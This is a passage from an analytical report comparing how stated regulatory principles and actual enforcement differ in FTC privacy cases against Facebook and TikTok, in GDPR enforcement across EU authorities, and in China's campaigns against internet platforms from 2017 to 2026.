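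The proceeding moved slowly. Meta had 30 days to answer, but after a series of extensions it filed its response on 1 April 2024, almost eleven months after the proposal, according to the FTC's case timeline, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025). Meanwhile, Meta asked a court to halt the proceeding. The Record reported that the judge refused, finding that Meta had shown neither irreparable harm nor a likelihood of success. In January 2025, twenty months after the proposal, the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* settled the preliminary question of whether the agency could modify consent orders. The commissioners concluded that it could, but they had not yet decided whether to ban anything.

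TikTok's case began under COPPA, so the FTC did not have to find a broken promise first. Musical.ly, TikTok's predecessor, accepted a consent decree over children's data in 2019. In 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok on a referral from the FTC, alleging further violations. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026) announced one of the largest recoveries ever in a COPPA case, with no finding of liability. TikTok was to pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million once a court cancelled the 2019 decree.

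The second payment suggests that TikTok saw the decree as a real burden, although the two sides may have had other reasons for dividing the money this way. It was also odd for an enforcer to accuse a company of violating children's privacy while under a decree, and then offer to remove the decree as part of the settlement. The department justified its approach by citing TikTok's new ownership and improved safeguards. A federal judge rejected the deal on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

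### Did light rules and a backstop work?

Thierer regards the American internet as the great success of permissionless innovation. Until 1989 the government prohibited commercial use of the network, and its managers treated commercial email as illegal. After the government lifted those restrictions in the early 1990s, inventors introduced web browsers, search engines and social networks in quick succession without having to ask anyone for permission. In *The Connected World*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Thierer (2015) credits Congress and the Clinton administration with protecting this freedom, partly through the Framework. He describes the FTC as a "backstop" that makes companies keep their privacy and security promises, and calls it remarkably active.

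His history is good evidence that a ban on online commerce was costly, but much weaker evidence against a general privacy law. The choice in 1997 was between self-regulation and some legal duties, and online business might have grown almost as fast if companies had needed consent before sharing personal data. The European Union already had a privacy directive by then, but the EU differed from the United States in too many other ways for a simple comparison of their internet industries to show whether the directive slowed growth.

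Later events undercut the backstop claim. When Thierer testified in February 2015, Facebook had, by the FTC's later account, been violating the agency's order for more than two years. The FTC had already caught the company once and obtained detailed promises from it, yet it did not open a second investigation until newspapers reported a scandal three years later. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2019) concluded that even a record penalty would not make a real difference and that Congress needed to give the FTC more authority and resources. From the opposite political direction, TechFreedom, a free-market think tank, described the settlement as a "moat" around Facebook's business. An elaborate compliance programme is a small expense for Facebook but could be a serious one for a start-up.

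Still, the critics have not shown that a general law would have brought more enforcement. COPPA created a clear duty and made first breaches punishable, but five years passed between the Musical.ly decree and the second complaint against TikTok, and two more passed before the settlement that the judge rejected. The second complaint against Facebook came seven years after its first order. Two companies are too few to establish a rate, but a stricter statute evidently does not guarantee a quick response from the same agency.

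The permissive principle probably lowered the penalty for a first broken promise about adults' data, which was normally zero. It did not keep penalties low for companies already under an order, or limit the FTC to the after-the-fact enforcement that Thierer recommends. Facebook's 2019 settlement requires a privacy review before every product launch, which resembles prior approval except that Facebook approves its own products. The FTC has since used the same general powers against sellers of AI products.

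Of the four accounts, the binding default explains this pattern best. Companies could collect adults' data by default, and the FTC had to find deception or injury before it could object. That rule stayed in place when the White House changed parties, but it changed for children after Congress changed the law. A simple partisan version of the common cause account explains the pattern less well, because a Republican majority imposed the record penalty.

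The timing of the Facebook case fits the delayed reversal account. The FTC tolerated the company's practices for years, then sharply increased enforcement after a scandal. But the reversal was mild by that account's standards, since Facebook paid about a month's revenue and kept its advertising business.

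## European data protection law and its many enforcers

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, an organisation may process personal data only if it has one of six legal bases, such as the person's consent. This reverses the American default on adults' data. The same text applies in every EU country and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but each country has its own enforcement authority, and Germany has several. The GDPR therefore shows how much enforcement can vary under the same principle and law.

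### How precautionary the GDPR is

Three duties express the GDPR's philosophy. Data protection by design requires a company to build safeguards into a product from the start. If processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people, the company must first carry out an impact assessment, which sets out the risks and the planned safeguards. Under the accountability principle, the company must be able to show that it complies.

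Accountability moves part of the burden of proof onto the company, as strong precaution would. In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data, partly because Google could not demonstrate that its processing in an Android feature was lawful, fair and transparent.

But the GDPR does not generally require prior approval. A company assesses its own risks and must consult the authority before launching only if a high risk remains despite its safeguards. The GDPR also abolished an older general duty to notify authorities about data processing. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) calls the approach "risk-based", with proportionate obligations. This approach is much closer to the Commission's mild version of precaution than to the Wingspread Statement.

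An authority can still impose something like prior approval on a company that has not properly assessed its data processing. Spain's data protection authority found that the airport operator AENA had used facial recognition on passengers without justifying the need for it. According to the European Data Protection Board's annual report (EDPB, 2026), the authority fined AENA €10 million and suspended all the company's biometric processing until it completes an impact assessment.

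### The one-stop-shop

If a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main EU base leads cases against it, under an arrangement known as the one-stop-shop. Google, Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads many of the largest cases.

The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can raise "relevant and reasoned" objections. The lead authority can then revise the draft. If it rejects the objections, it sends the case to the European Data Protection Board, made up of the heads of the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor. The Board's decision binds the lead authority. In an emergency, any authority can bypass this procedure and act on its own territory for up to three months.

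Few cases reach the Board. The European Commission counted around 1,500 draft decisions by late 2023 and nine disputes that the Board had settled. But in all nine, the Board told the lead authority to change its draft.

WhatsApp's case shows how much a change to a draft decision can matter. In December 2018 the Irish authority began to investigate whether WhatsApp had clearly explained how it used people's data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. Two years later, its draft decision proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. According to SCL's *WhatsApp Ireland fined €225 million for GDPR breaches* (2021), eight other authorities objected and Ireland could not reach a consensus with them. The final fine was €225 million.

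On 28 July 2021 the Board instructed Ireland to reassess the fine and increase it. Ireland had used turnover only to calculate the legal maximum, but now had to consider the whole Facebook group's turnover when setting the amount. It also had to take every infringement into account. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* imposed a fine of €225 million, a reprimand and an order to comply.

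WhatsApp's final fine was 4.5 to 7.5 times the draft fine, for the same conduct under the same law. This comparison is cleaner than the one in the American hazardous-waste study, where the federal penalty for each state case was only an estimate. It is also an extreme case, since authorities refer only their worst disagreements to the Board. Even the higher fine was far below the legal maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover. Facebook's revenue in 2020 was about $86 billion, so the maximum was roughly $3.4 billion, and WhatsApp's fine was about 8% of that.

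WhatsApp called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal (Humphries, 2021, *WhatsApp fined a record 225 mln euro by Ireland over privacy*). In February 2026, more than four years later, the EU's highest court was still ruling on whether WhatsApp could challenge the Board's decision directly.

### The same law in different hands

The number and size of fines in 2025 varied enormously, on figures from the EDPB:

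| Authority | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany (all authorities) | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |

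Slovakia issued the most fines of any country, but their total value was less than a thousandth of Ireland's. Almost all of Ireland's total came from a single €530 million fine against TikTok for sending European users' data to China. Ranking countries by number of fines and by total value would therefore give nearly opposite impressions of which are strict.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) advises caution with such totals because some authorities keep their fines confidential, appeals can reduce fines, and the French figure may include penalties under other privacy laws.

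Complaints provide a rough way to adjust for workload. In 2022 the German authorities received 32,300 complaints and made 3,261 decisions imposing corrective measures, which include warnings, reprimands, orders and fines. That is about one decision for every ten complaints. Spain had one for every 20. The Netherlands had 13,133 complaints and 17 such decisions, or one for every 770. These are not success rates, because authorities also open cases on their own initiative and settle many complaints informally. Still, those differences probably don't fully explain a gap of almost 80 times between Germany and the Netherlands.

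Fines are rarer still. noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group that brings many GDPR complaints itself, analysed the Board's statistics in *Data Protection Day* and found that on average only 1.3% of cases end in a fine. The rate among genuine breaches that reach an authority could be much higher, because several authorities consider most of the complaints they receive trivial or unfounded. But many breaches never reach an authority, which lowers the overall chance that a breach leads to a fine.

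How long a case takes depends heavily on what kind of case it is. The European Commission reports that the median time to close a complaint ranged from one month in Denmark to 12 months in the slowest country, with Ireland at three months. But the Irish inquiry into Google's location data lasted from February 2020 to September 2026, and the one into TikTok's data transfers took about three and a half years. Medians that combine disputes over one person's file with investigations of global companies reveal little about how long the investigations take. Small cases are not always quick either. Noyb's chair, Max Schrems, complains in *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* that Austrian decisions due within six months often take three years, even for an illegal cookie banner.

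Money explains some of this, but critics and officials disagree about how much. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) says in *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* that underfunding and staff shortages hamper the authorities. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, is less sympathetic. Its *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) puts the authorities' combined budgets at €326.7 million in 2022, and Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association* reports the ICCL as saying that this was double the 2016 level. The budget of Austria's authority more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, but noyb was evidently still dissatisfied. However, extra money may take years to produce decisions, and complaints also grew.

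The law itself varies somewhat between countries. Each country can set its own age for children's consent, for example, and Danish law leaves fines to the courts. But many companies and organisations told the European Commission that fragmentation comes mainly from how authorities interpret the GDPR. The authorities in three countries hold three different views on the proper legal basis for using patients' data in a clinical trial.

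### Ireland and its critics

Schrems has called Ireland the "go to" jurisdiction for non-enforcement, although noyb finds problems in nearly every country. The ICCL calculated that the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU-level cases, and that it had overruled only one other country, once. The ICCL also objected that 83% of cross-border complaints to Ireland ended in an "amicable resolution" between the company and the complainant.

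The 75% figure is less damning than it sounds, because the Board had settled only nine disputes by late 2023, so the figure must rest on about ten Irish decisions at most. Ireland also leads far more of the contentious cases than any other authority, which gives it more chances to lose a vote. Amicable settlements are common in Austria, Hungary and Luxembourg as well. The European Commission regards them as an effective way to satisfy complainants quickly, but they leave the company free to treat everyone else as before.

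Ireland's authority can cite its output in its defence. Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'* gives its 2025 figures as 11,734 cases concluded, 12% more than in 2024, and 208 cross-border complaints, up 43%. The authority had also imposed about two-thirds of the €4.2 billion in GDPR fines that the European Commission counted in 2024. Its €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023 remains the largest GDPR fine, and TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025* lists its fine against TikTok as the highest of 2025.

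The Meta fine is questionable evidence for the defence, because Ireland had not wanted to impose it. Ireland's draft proposed only suspending Meta's data transfers to the United States, and it argued that adding a fine would be disproportionate. The Board ordered the fine anyway. In three other cases, Ireland argued before the EU's General Court that the Board had exceeded its powers, and the court dismissed its claims in January 2025.

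The open conflict has since subsided. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that the Board made no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, although one-stop-shop procedures rose from 982 to 1,299. The Board takes the lack of binding decisions as a sign of growing consensus. Lead authorities may also have learned what their colleagues will accept, or the other authorities may have decided that objecting was not worth the delay. The number of disputes alone does not show which of these explanations apply.

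The figures each side prefers to cite don't show how little of the fines has been collected. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish fine* (2026), Ireland has levied about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, or 0.4%. A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and appeals delay this. The courts may eventually confirm most of the fines, but so far the FTC has collected far more from its single settlement with Facebook, which the company agreed not to contest, than Ireland has from all its GDPR fines. Ranking the two systems by their stated principles would have predicted the reverse.

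### Italy's action against ChatGPT

OpenAI had no base in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no lead authority and any EU country's regulator could act. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, issued an emergency ban. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks and restored the service after adding privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

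The Garante was precautionary in the strong sense, since it stopped ChatGPT before finishing its investigation. Every other authority had the same power that spring, but none imposed a ban.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been transparent with users. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court did not examine the alleged infringements. The court held that Italy had lost jurisdiction when OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, after the events in question but before the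 Garante's decision.

On that reasoning, a company can change its enforcer in the middle of an investigation by opening an office. The one-stop-shop has a good purpose, to spare companies contradictory orders in 30 countries. But it gives them a reason to care which authority they get, and the Italian case suggests that they can sometimes choose after an investigation has begun. The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem by having the European Commission enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

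### Faster procedures and looser rules

EU Regulation 2025/2518 applies from 2 April 2027. The law firm Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* traces it to criticism of slow complaint handling and inconsistent national procedures. The regulation introduces common criteria for admitting cross-border complaints, clearer rights for both parties, and deadlines. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. Ireland's Google inquiry took 79 months from start to finish. It is uncertain whether authorities will meet the new deadlines, since noyb complains that Austria's authority already misses an existing legal deadline.

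The duties may become lighter. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would, among other things, narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data. According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*, the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor warned in February 2026 that the proposal would reduce the scope of protection.

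The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition but supported changes to help AI developers. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) ("More AI training, less data protection") explains that companies could train on personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interest", while people would keep a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that.

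### What varies when the principle does not

The GDPR's principles predict a company's obligations fairly well. Anywhere in the EU, a company must have a legal basis for processing personal data, assess serious risks beforehand and be able to justify what it does. The binding default account explains this link between principles and obligations, because legislators wrote the burden of proof into the text.

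European data protection authorities have the same powers but differ in how often they act on complaints, whether they prefer hundreds of small fines or a few very large ones, and whether they will stop a product before they finish investigating. Ireland has issued only a handful of fines, which fits the Australian finding that agencies use formal sanctions less when they oversee few firms. But the Dutch authority fines just as rarely, so Ireland's unusual concentration of technology companies cannot be the whole explanation. Critics suspect that Ireland is protecting an industry it depends on, but the Irish regulator's draft decisions are also consistent with a sincere and narrower view of proportionality.

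The symbolic account explains the unpaid fines better than the whole record. Authorities have also ordered companies to change or suspend their processing, and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found that enforcement had led companies to take data protection seriously. A company can estimate its expected sanction better from its lead authority's past decisions than from the GDPR's philosophy, though WhatsApp would have underestimated its fine by at least €175 million if it had relied on Ireland's draft decision.

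## China's internet platforms, 2017 to 2026

China's leaders announced a principle of "inclusive prudence" for internet platforms, the companies that connect shoppers with sellers or riders with drivers. The leaders mostly left regulators to decide what it required, whereas the GDPR set out detailed duties that applied from a fixed date. Regulators did little for about three years. Then, in less than two years, they fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), the food delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan and the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan.

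### The tolerant years

In June 2017, Premier Li Keqiang urged officials to adopt the principle and told an international business forum, Summer Davos, that an "accommodating and prudent" approach had helped China's technology companies to develop. He also endorsed the approach in his annual reports on the government's work, as Zhang (2022) documents in *Agility Over Stability*. He listed it among the government's actions in 2018 and promised to continue it in 2019 and 2020. He delivered the 2020 report in May, seven months before the government changed its priorities.

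In practice, regulators tolerated a lot. Hou, who has analysed China's antitrust decisions on platforms, describes the approach as "almost no regulation at all", which is a little too strong. Didi and Uber grew very large in China while ride-hailing was in a legal grey area, and the government legalised it only in 2016. A draft of the ride-hailing rules would have required companies to sign labour contracts with their drivers. After companies lobbied against this, the final version let them choose other kinds of contract.

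Regulators also ignored mergers. China restricts foreign investment in internet companies, and many platforms avoid the restriction through a variable interest entity. In this structure, foreign investors buy shares in an offshore company, whose Chinese subsidiary has contracts that entitle it to the profits of a separate Chinese business. Officials worried that reviewing a merger involving this structure would look like approving the structure. Alibaba and Tencent therefore made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the competition authority, which did not review a filing for a merger involving this structure until April 2020.

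The best-documented example of tolerance is Alibaba's "choose one from two" rule, which barred merchants from also selling on a competing site. Its competitor JD.com complained to the authorities in 2015. According to Zhang, the authorities opened no formal antitrust investigation and instead used weaker laws with low maximum fines, which companies paid as a cost of doing business.

China had had an Anti-Monopoly Law since 2008, but nobody had enforced its duties against the large platforms. In these antitrust cases, inclusive prudence therefore predicted how the law was enforced better than it predicted what the law required.

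The principle may not fully explain regulators' apparent tolerance, some of which was probably due to a lack of capacity. Until 2018 three agencies shared responsibility for antitrust, and the one that handled most abuses of market power had only about a dozen antitrust staff. That year the government merged their antitrust work into a new agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR).

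New obligations reflected the leadership's attitude. The E-Commerce Law of 2018 took five years, with more than 100 public conferences and four rounds of legislative review. Platforms lobbied throughout, and the final text dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties in earlier drafts. The Cyber Security Law took about a year to draft because leaders saw it as a matter of national security and wanted it quickly.

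### The antitrust campaign

In November 2020 the government halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In December it adopted a new priority, "strengthening anti-monopoly and preventing disordered capital expansion", and the market regulator, SAMR, opened an investigation into Alibaba. SAMR announced the 18.2 billion yuan fine less than four months later, on 10 April 2021.

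Alibaba's offence was largely the same exclusivity practice that JD.com had complained about in 2015. The Anti-Monopoly Law was also the same, since the legislature did not revise it until 2022. But the government had become more willing to enforce it, and a different agency was now responsible for doing so.

Hou counts 107 SAMR decisions against platforms by the end of 2024:

| Type of decision | Number |
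|---|---|
| Failure to notify a merger | 102 |
| Abuse of a dominant position | 4 |
| Merger blocked | 1 |

Fines came to more than 22 billion yuan. Over nine-tenths of that came from Alibaba and Meituan, which had forced their business customers into exclusive deals. Most of the campaign's decisions, however, concerned unreported mergers from the years when regulators were more tolerant.

SAMR also used softer laws on a much larger scale. *Tech regulation in China brings in sweeping changes*, by MERICS, a Berlin-based institute that studies China, reports more than 3,000 cases of unfair competition and 206 million yuan in fines in the first half of 2021. The fines averaged less than 70,000 yuan per case, a trivial sum for a large platform.

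Hou thinks the big decisions were formalistic. SAMR inferred Alibaba's dominance largely from its market share, although that share had fallen from 76% of sales in 2015 to 61% in 2019 as a newcomer, Pinduoduo, took customers from it. By March 2021 Pinduoduo had more active users than Alibaba. Hou argues that Pinduoduo's success is hard to reconcile with SAMR's finding that Alibaba was shutting out competitors, and that the agency could not have collected enough market data in a few months to prove that finding. SAMR did not quantify the harm to competition in either the Alibaba or the Meituan case.

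The missing measurements are a serious flaw. The falling market share is less conclusive, because a dominant company could impose exclusive deals to slow a rival's growth.

Hou has similar doubts about the merger cases. SAMR blocked a merger of two video game streaming companies, Huya and Douyu, although Tencent already had sole control of Huya and joint control of Douyu. On his reading, this was a reorganisation within one group, which merger law does not cover. An unreported merger in 2016 had given Tencent more than 80% of the music streaming market. SAMR imposed conditions on the company but didn't make it sell anything. The first decision was too strict and the second too lenient, as one might expect from an agency under pressure to act quickly.

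He also argues that the fines deterred too little. Alibaba's share price rose by 6% in the days after the decision against it, and Meituan's by 8%, adding more to each company's market value than the fine it had to pay. This is weak evidence, because investors had known about the investigations for months and the rises may only mean that they had feared something worse.

A later case supports his conclusion better. In 2026, SAMR found that the travel company Trip.com had been pushing hotels into exclusive deals since 2020. If so, Trip.com continued for years after SAMR had fined Alibaba and Meituan for much the same thing.

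Obligations tightened less than enforcement did. Defining the relevant market often decides whether a company counts as dominant, but SAMR's draft antitrust guidelines for platforms, published in November 2020, would have let it skip this step in difficult cases. The final version, three months later, removed that provision and gave companies more possible defences. In October 2021 SAMR proposed special duties for very large platforms, similar to those in the EU's Digital Markets Act. Hou estimates that these duties would have covered about 30 companies. More than three years later, SAMR had still not adopted them. Companies were therefore able to weaken or outlast some of the proposed rules even during the harshest period of enforcement.

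### Didi

In data protection, by contrast, both the duties and the enforcement became stricter. China enacted a Data Security Law and a Personal Information Protection Law in 2021. On 2 July that year, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an agency directly under the Communist Party's Central Committee, announced a cybersecurity review of Didi. Didi had listed its shares in New York two days earlier, although the CAC had reportedly suggested that it wait.

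The CAC stopped Didi from registering new users and had its app removed from app stores. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in July. New users could not sign up again until January 2023, about 18 months after the review began.

The fall in Didi's market value probably hurt the company more than the fine did. Didi lost $38 billion in value in the first month of the review, about 30 times the fine. Some of that fall may reflect investors' wider fears about Chinese technology companies, but a measure of enforcement that counted only fines would clearly miss much of what happened to Didi.

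The CAC also explained itself less than SAMR did. SAMR's published decision on Alibaba set out its evidence and legal reasoning, while the CAC issued a short announcement on Didi and answers to press questions. The CAC cited national security as its reason for not explaining fully, according to an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China in a forum published by Stanford University's DigiChina project (2023). The CAC relied partly on the new privacy law, which did not exist at the time of some of the conduct it punished. Other companies could learn from the case that defying the CAC was dangerous, but not exactly which data practices to change.

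### Zhang's model of the swings

Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that these abrupt changes are a product of how China is governed. Her model has several steps:

1. China's top leaders want growth, and in the 2010s they saw platforms as a new source of it. They are powerful generalists who know little about any particular industry, so they leave most decisions to specialised regulators.
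2. The regulators' careers depend on their superiors. When leaders promote innovation, officials avoid strong action that might slow it. The anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 made them even more afraid of a mistake.
3. Companies use this period well. They hire former officials, fund academics and sell early stakes to investors with political connections. They also exploit the gaps between agencies.
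4. Complaints from the public are muted. Censorship limits protest, and most individual losses are too small to be worth a formal complaint. Workers and customers have to "yelp" to be heard, sometimes through desperate acts.
5. Harm builds up, and regulators are slow to report it to the leaders.
6. A crisis finally gets the leaders' attention, and they order a campaign. Every agency now has a reason to be strict, partly because a campaign is a chance to gain power. Few companies go to court, so judges rarely restrain the agencies. Alibaba thanked the regulators after they fined it.

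In an earlier version of the paper, from 2021, Zhang compares the outcome to "bang-bang" control, an engineering term for a controller that switches abruptly between two states. A simple thermostat, for example, runs the heater at full power or not at all.

Slow information can make enforcement harsher even when leaders' tolerance for harm stays the same. Suppose that harm starts at zero and grows by 10 points a year while regulators do nothing, and that leaders order a campaign when they learn it has reached 20. If they learn immediately, the campaign starts after two years, but if the news takes three years to reach them, it starts after five, when harm is at 50. They then face a problem two and a half times as large and will probably respond more harshly.

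This provides a mechanism for the delayed reversal account and explains why tolerance could end without a change of leaders. Xi Jinping was party leader and Li Keqiang was premier both before and during the campaign. In the model, the stated principle helps cause the later crackdown, because officials take it as a signal not to report bad news.

There is quite good evidence that the regulators were cautious, as JD.com's complaint illustrates. The claim that leaders lacked information is harder to establish, because by Zhang's own account Alibaba and Tencent got their reports on the E-Commerce Law to Xi and Li. The leaders may therefore have had plenty of information, most of it from the platforms' side.

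The crisis in the model also matches events only loosely. In 2018, the murders of female passengers by drivers on Didi's carpooling service caused a public uproar. Didi shut the service down, and regulators in several large cities ordered it to improve its safety checks, but no national campaign against platforms followed. Zhang traces the start of the 2020 campaign to a speech in which Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators. China's leaders apparently did not regard the passengers' deaths as a crisis, so a firm using the model to predict a crackdown would have to guess which events they would regard as one.

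### Was it a crackdown?

In DigiChina's forum, Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, objects to the phrase "tech crackdown" and prefers "rectification". Robotics, semiconductors and biotechnology were nearly or completely unaffected, and venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. Beijing did not want to get rid of platforms, except possibly online tutoring companies, which it forced to become non-profits. "Crackdown" also suggests something temporary, whereas he expected the new approach to last.

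Creemers adds that the change should not have surprised firms, because they had enough warning in the policy documents, if not in the slogan. Drafting of the two data laws began in 2018, and in 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a policy agenda for platforms that outlined many of the later interventions.

He is persuasive about the direction of policy but less so about its intensity. He concedes that companies might not have anticipated "the sheer intensity" of it, which is much of what they need to predict. Reading in a document that new competition rules were coming would not have led Alibaba to expect an 18.2 billion yuan fine within two years.

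His prediction that the change would last has proved fairly accurate. Enforcement after 2022 settled somewhere between the two extremes, which also counts against a strict version of the thermostat comparison.

### Easing, then new cases

Officials began to soften their language in spring 2022, when pandemic lockdowns were hurting the economy. ChinaFile's *Is Beijing Changing Tack on Big Tech?* (2022) collected experts' reactions to reassuring remarks by Vice Premier Liu He. One contributor thought that the authorities did not want to depress markets unnecessarily but that closer supervision would be permanent. The CAC fined Didi two months later, so the softer language did not bring an immediate end to large penalties.

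The easing was clearer by December 2022, when the leadership's annual economic conference encouraged platforms to contribute more to growth and jobs. In January 2023 a senior financial regulator, Guo Shuqing, said the rectification of 14 platform companies' financial businesses was "basically complete". Officials promised "normalized supervision", meaning steady oversight instead of a campaign. DigiChina's contributors disagreed about how much had changed. The Trivium analyst thought SAMR had signalled that it would go easy on enforcement, while an economist at the Peterson Institute pointed out that Guo spoke only for financial regulators.

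In late 2024 the government turned to writing rules. Caixin's *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* (2025) contrasts this phase with earlier ones, which tried to curb monopolies and the platforms' expansion. Officials now wanted more transparent algorithms and a fairer balance of power between platforms, their suppliers and their users. An e-commerce researcher quoted by China Daily saw platform rules from December 2025 as a move from "centralized rectification" to "rule-building".

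Large penalties returned in April 2026, when SAMR penalised seven e-commerce and delivery platforms, including Pinduoduo, Meituan and JD.com, for letting unlicensed food businesses sell through their apps. The Beijing News (2026) reports penalties totalling 3.597 billion yuan, with a further 19.7 million yuan in fines on the companies' legal representatives and food safety directors. This is the closest of the large platform cases to ordinary safety enforcement. SAMR also penalised individuals, which the FTC avoided in its settlement with Facebook.

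The Trip.com decision followed on 25 July. SAMR had received many complaints in 2025 and opened its investigation in January 2026. According to Global Times' *China’s top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026), the company offered hotels more visibility on its site if they stopped working with its rivals. It also used its rules and software to make hotels give it the lowest price on the internet. Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026) reports that SAMR fined the company 3.521 billion yuan and confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains. Trip.com also had to refund 122 million yuan it had taken from hotels.

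| Year | Company | Main breach | Penalty (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Alibaba | Exclusive deals with merchants | 18.2 billion |
| 2021 | Meituan | Exclusive deals with restaurants | 3.4 billion |
| 2022 | Didi | Data protection and security | 8 billion |
| 2026 | Seven platforms | Unlicensed food sellers | 3.6 billion |
| 2026 | Trip.com | Exclusive deals and price demands on hotels | 5.2 billion |

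Trip.com's penalty was smaller than Alibaba's but larger relative to the company's sales. Trip.com's 2025 revenue was 62.4 billion yuan, according to Wency Chen's *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty* (2026). The fine alone was 5.6% of that revenue, and the whole penalty was 8.3%. Alibaba's fine was 4% of its domestic sales in 2019. By this measure, "normalized supervision" was at least as severe as the campaign.

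Unlike the FTC in the Facebook case, SAMR quantified the illegal gains, in this case Trip.com's. The fine and confiscation totaled about 3.1 times that amount. A penalty of that size makes such conduct unprofitable on average only if the regulator catches at least about one case in three. Trip.com's conduct had lasted about five years before SAMR opened its investigation, so the actual rate may be lower.

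Enforcement in 2026 was less sweeping, and many of the other actions were mild. CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026), a law firm's list of cases up to April, includes a 26.7 million yuan penalty on the shopping arm of the video app Kuaishou and a February meeting at which SAMR told seven platform companies to obey the law in their promotions. In June, Beijing's market regulator summoned five shopping platforms before a sales festival. Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026) says that Taobao had advertised a "10 billion yuan subsidy" without confirming that it had invested that much.

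Regulators sometimes got companies to make substantial changes through pressure, without a large fine. Under SAMR's supervision, Huolala, which matches customers with truck drivers, stopped using algorithms to push down drivers' pay. Huolala also cut its average commission from about 11% to 9%, which The Beijing News says will save drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year.

In Frank Chen's *‘Not a crackdown’* (2026), the economist Zhu Tian says of the new cases, "It's not a crackdown," although he understands why investors remember 2021. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) likewise presents the Trip.com case as regular oversight. State media would probably say this even during a crackdown, but the record so far supports the description, since the 2026 cases came one at a time and mostly under existing laws.

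### The words that stayed in the law

Inclusive prudence remained law throughout the years of harsh enforcement. In 2022, Liu still cited Article 55 of the business environment regulation, which sets out the principle, as a current duty. The article was therefore in force while SAMR left the platforms alone, when it later fined Alibaba, and while the CAC kept Didi out of the app stores.

Article 55 did not restrain the agencies because it was so vague that it gave companies little to enforce against them. A regulator could call the fine on Alibaba "prudent" and the previous five years "inclusive" without contradicting the text. The binding default account can hold only where the rule is more specific than this.

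Political statements changed more than the law did. The antitrust slogan of December 2020 expressed a new priority, and leaders changed their emphasis again in 2022. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 promises innovation and healthy development for platforms, and stronger supervision of their data, algorithms, user traffic and rules. The sentence containing these promises, quoted in a commentary on the Chongqing news site Hualong (2026), does not mention tolerance.

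A company would have learned more from these changes of emphasis than from the permanent principle, but often too late to be useful. The December 2020 slogan appeared a month after the government halted Ant's listing, and in the same month that SAMR began investigating Alibaba. In September 2026, two months after Trip.com received its penalty, a SAMR vice minister promised tighter antitrust enforcement until 2030 (Global Times, *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition*, 2026).

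## Online lending and Ant Group in China

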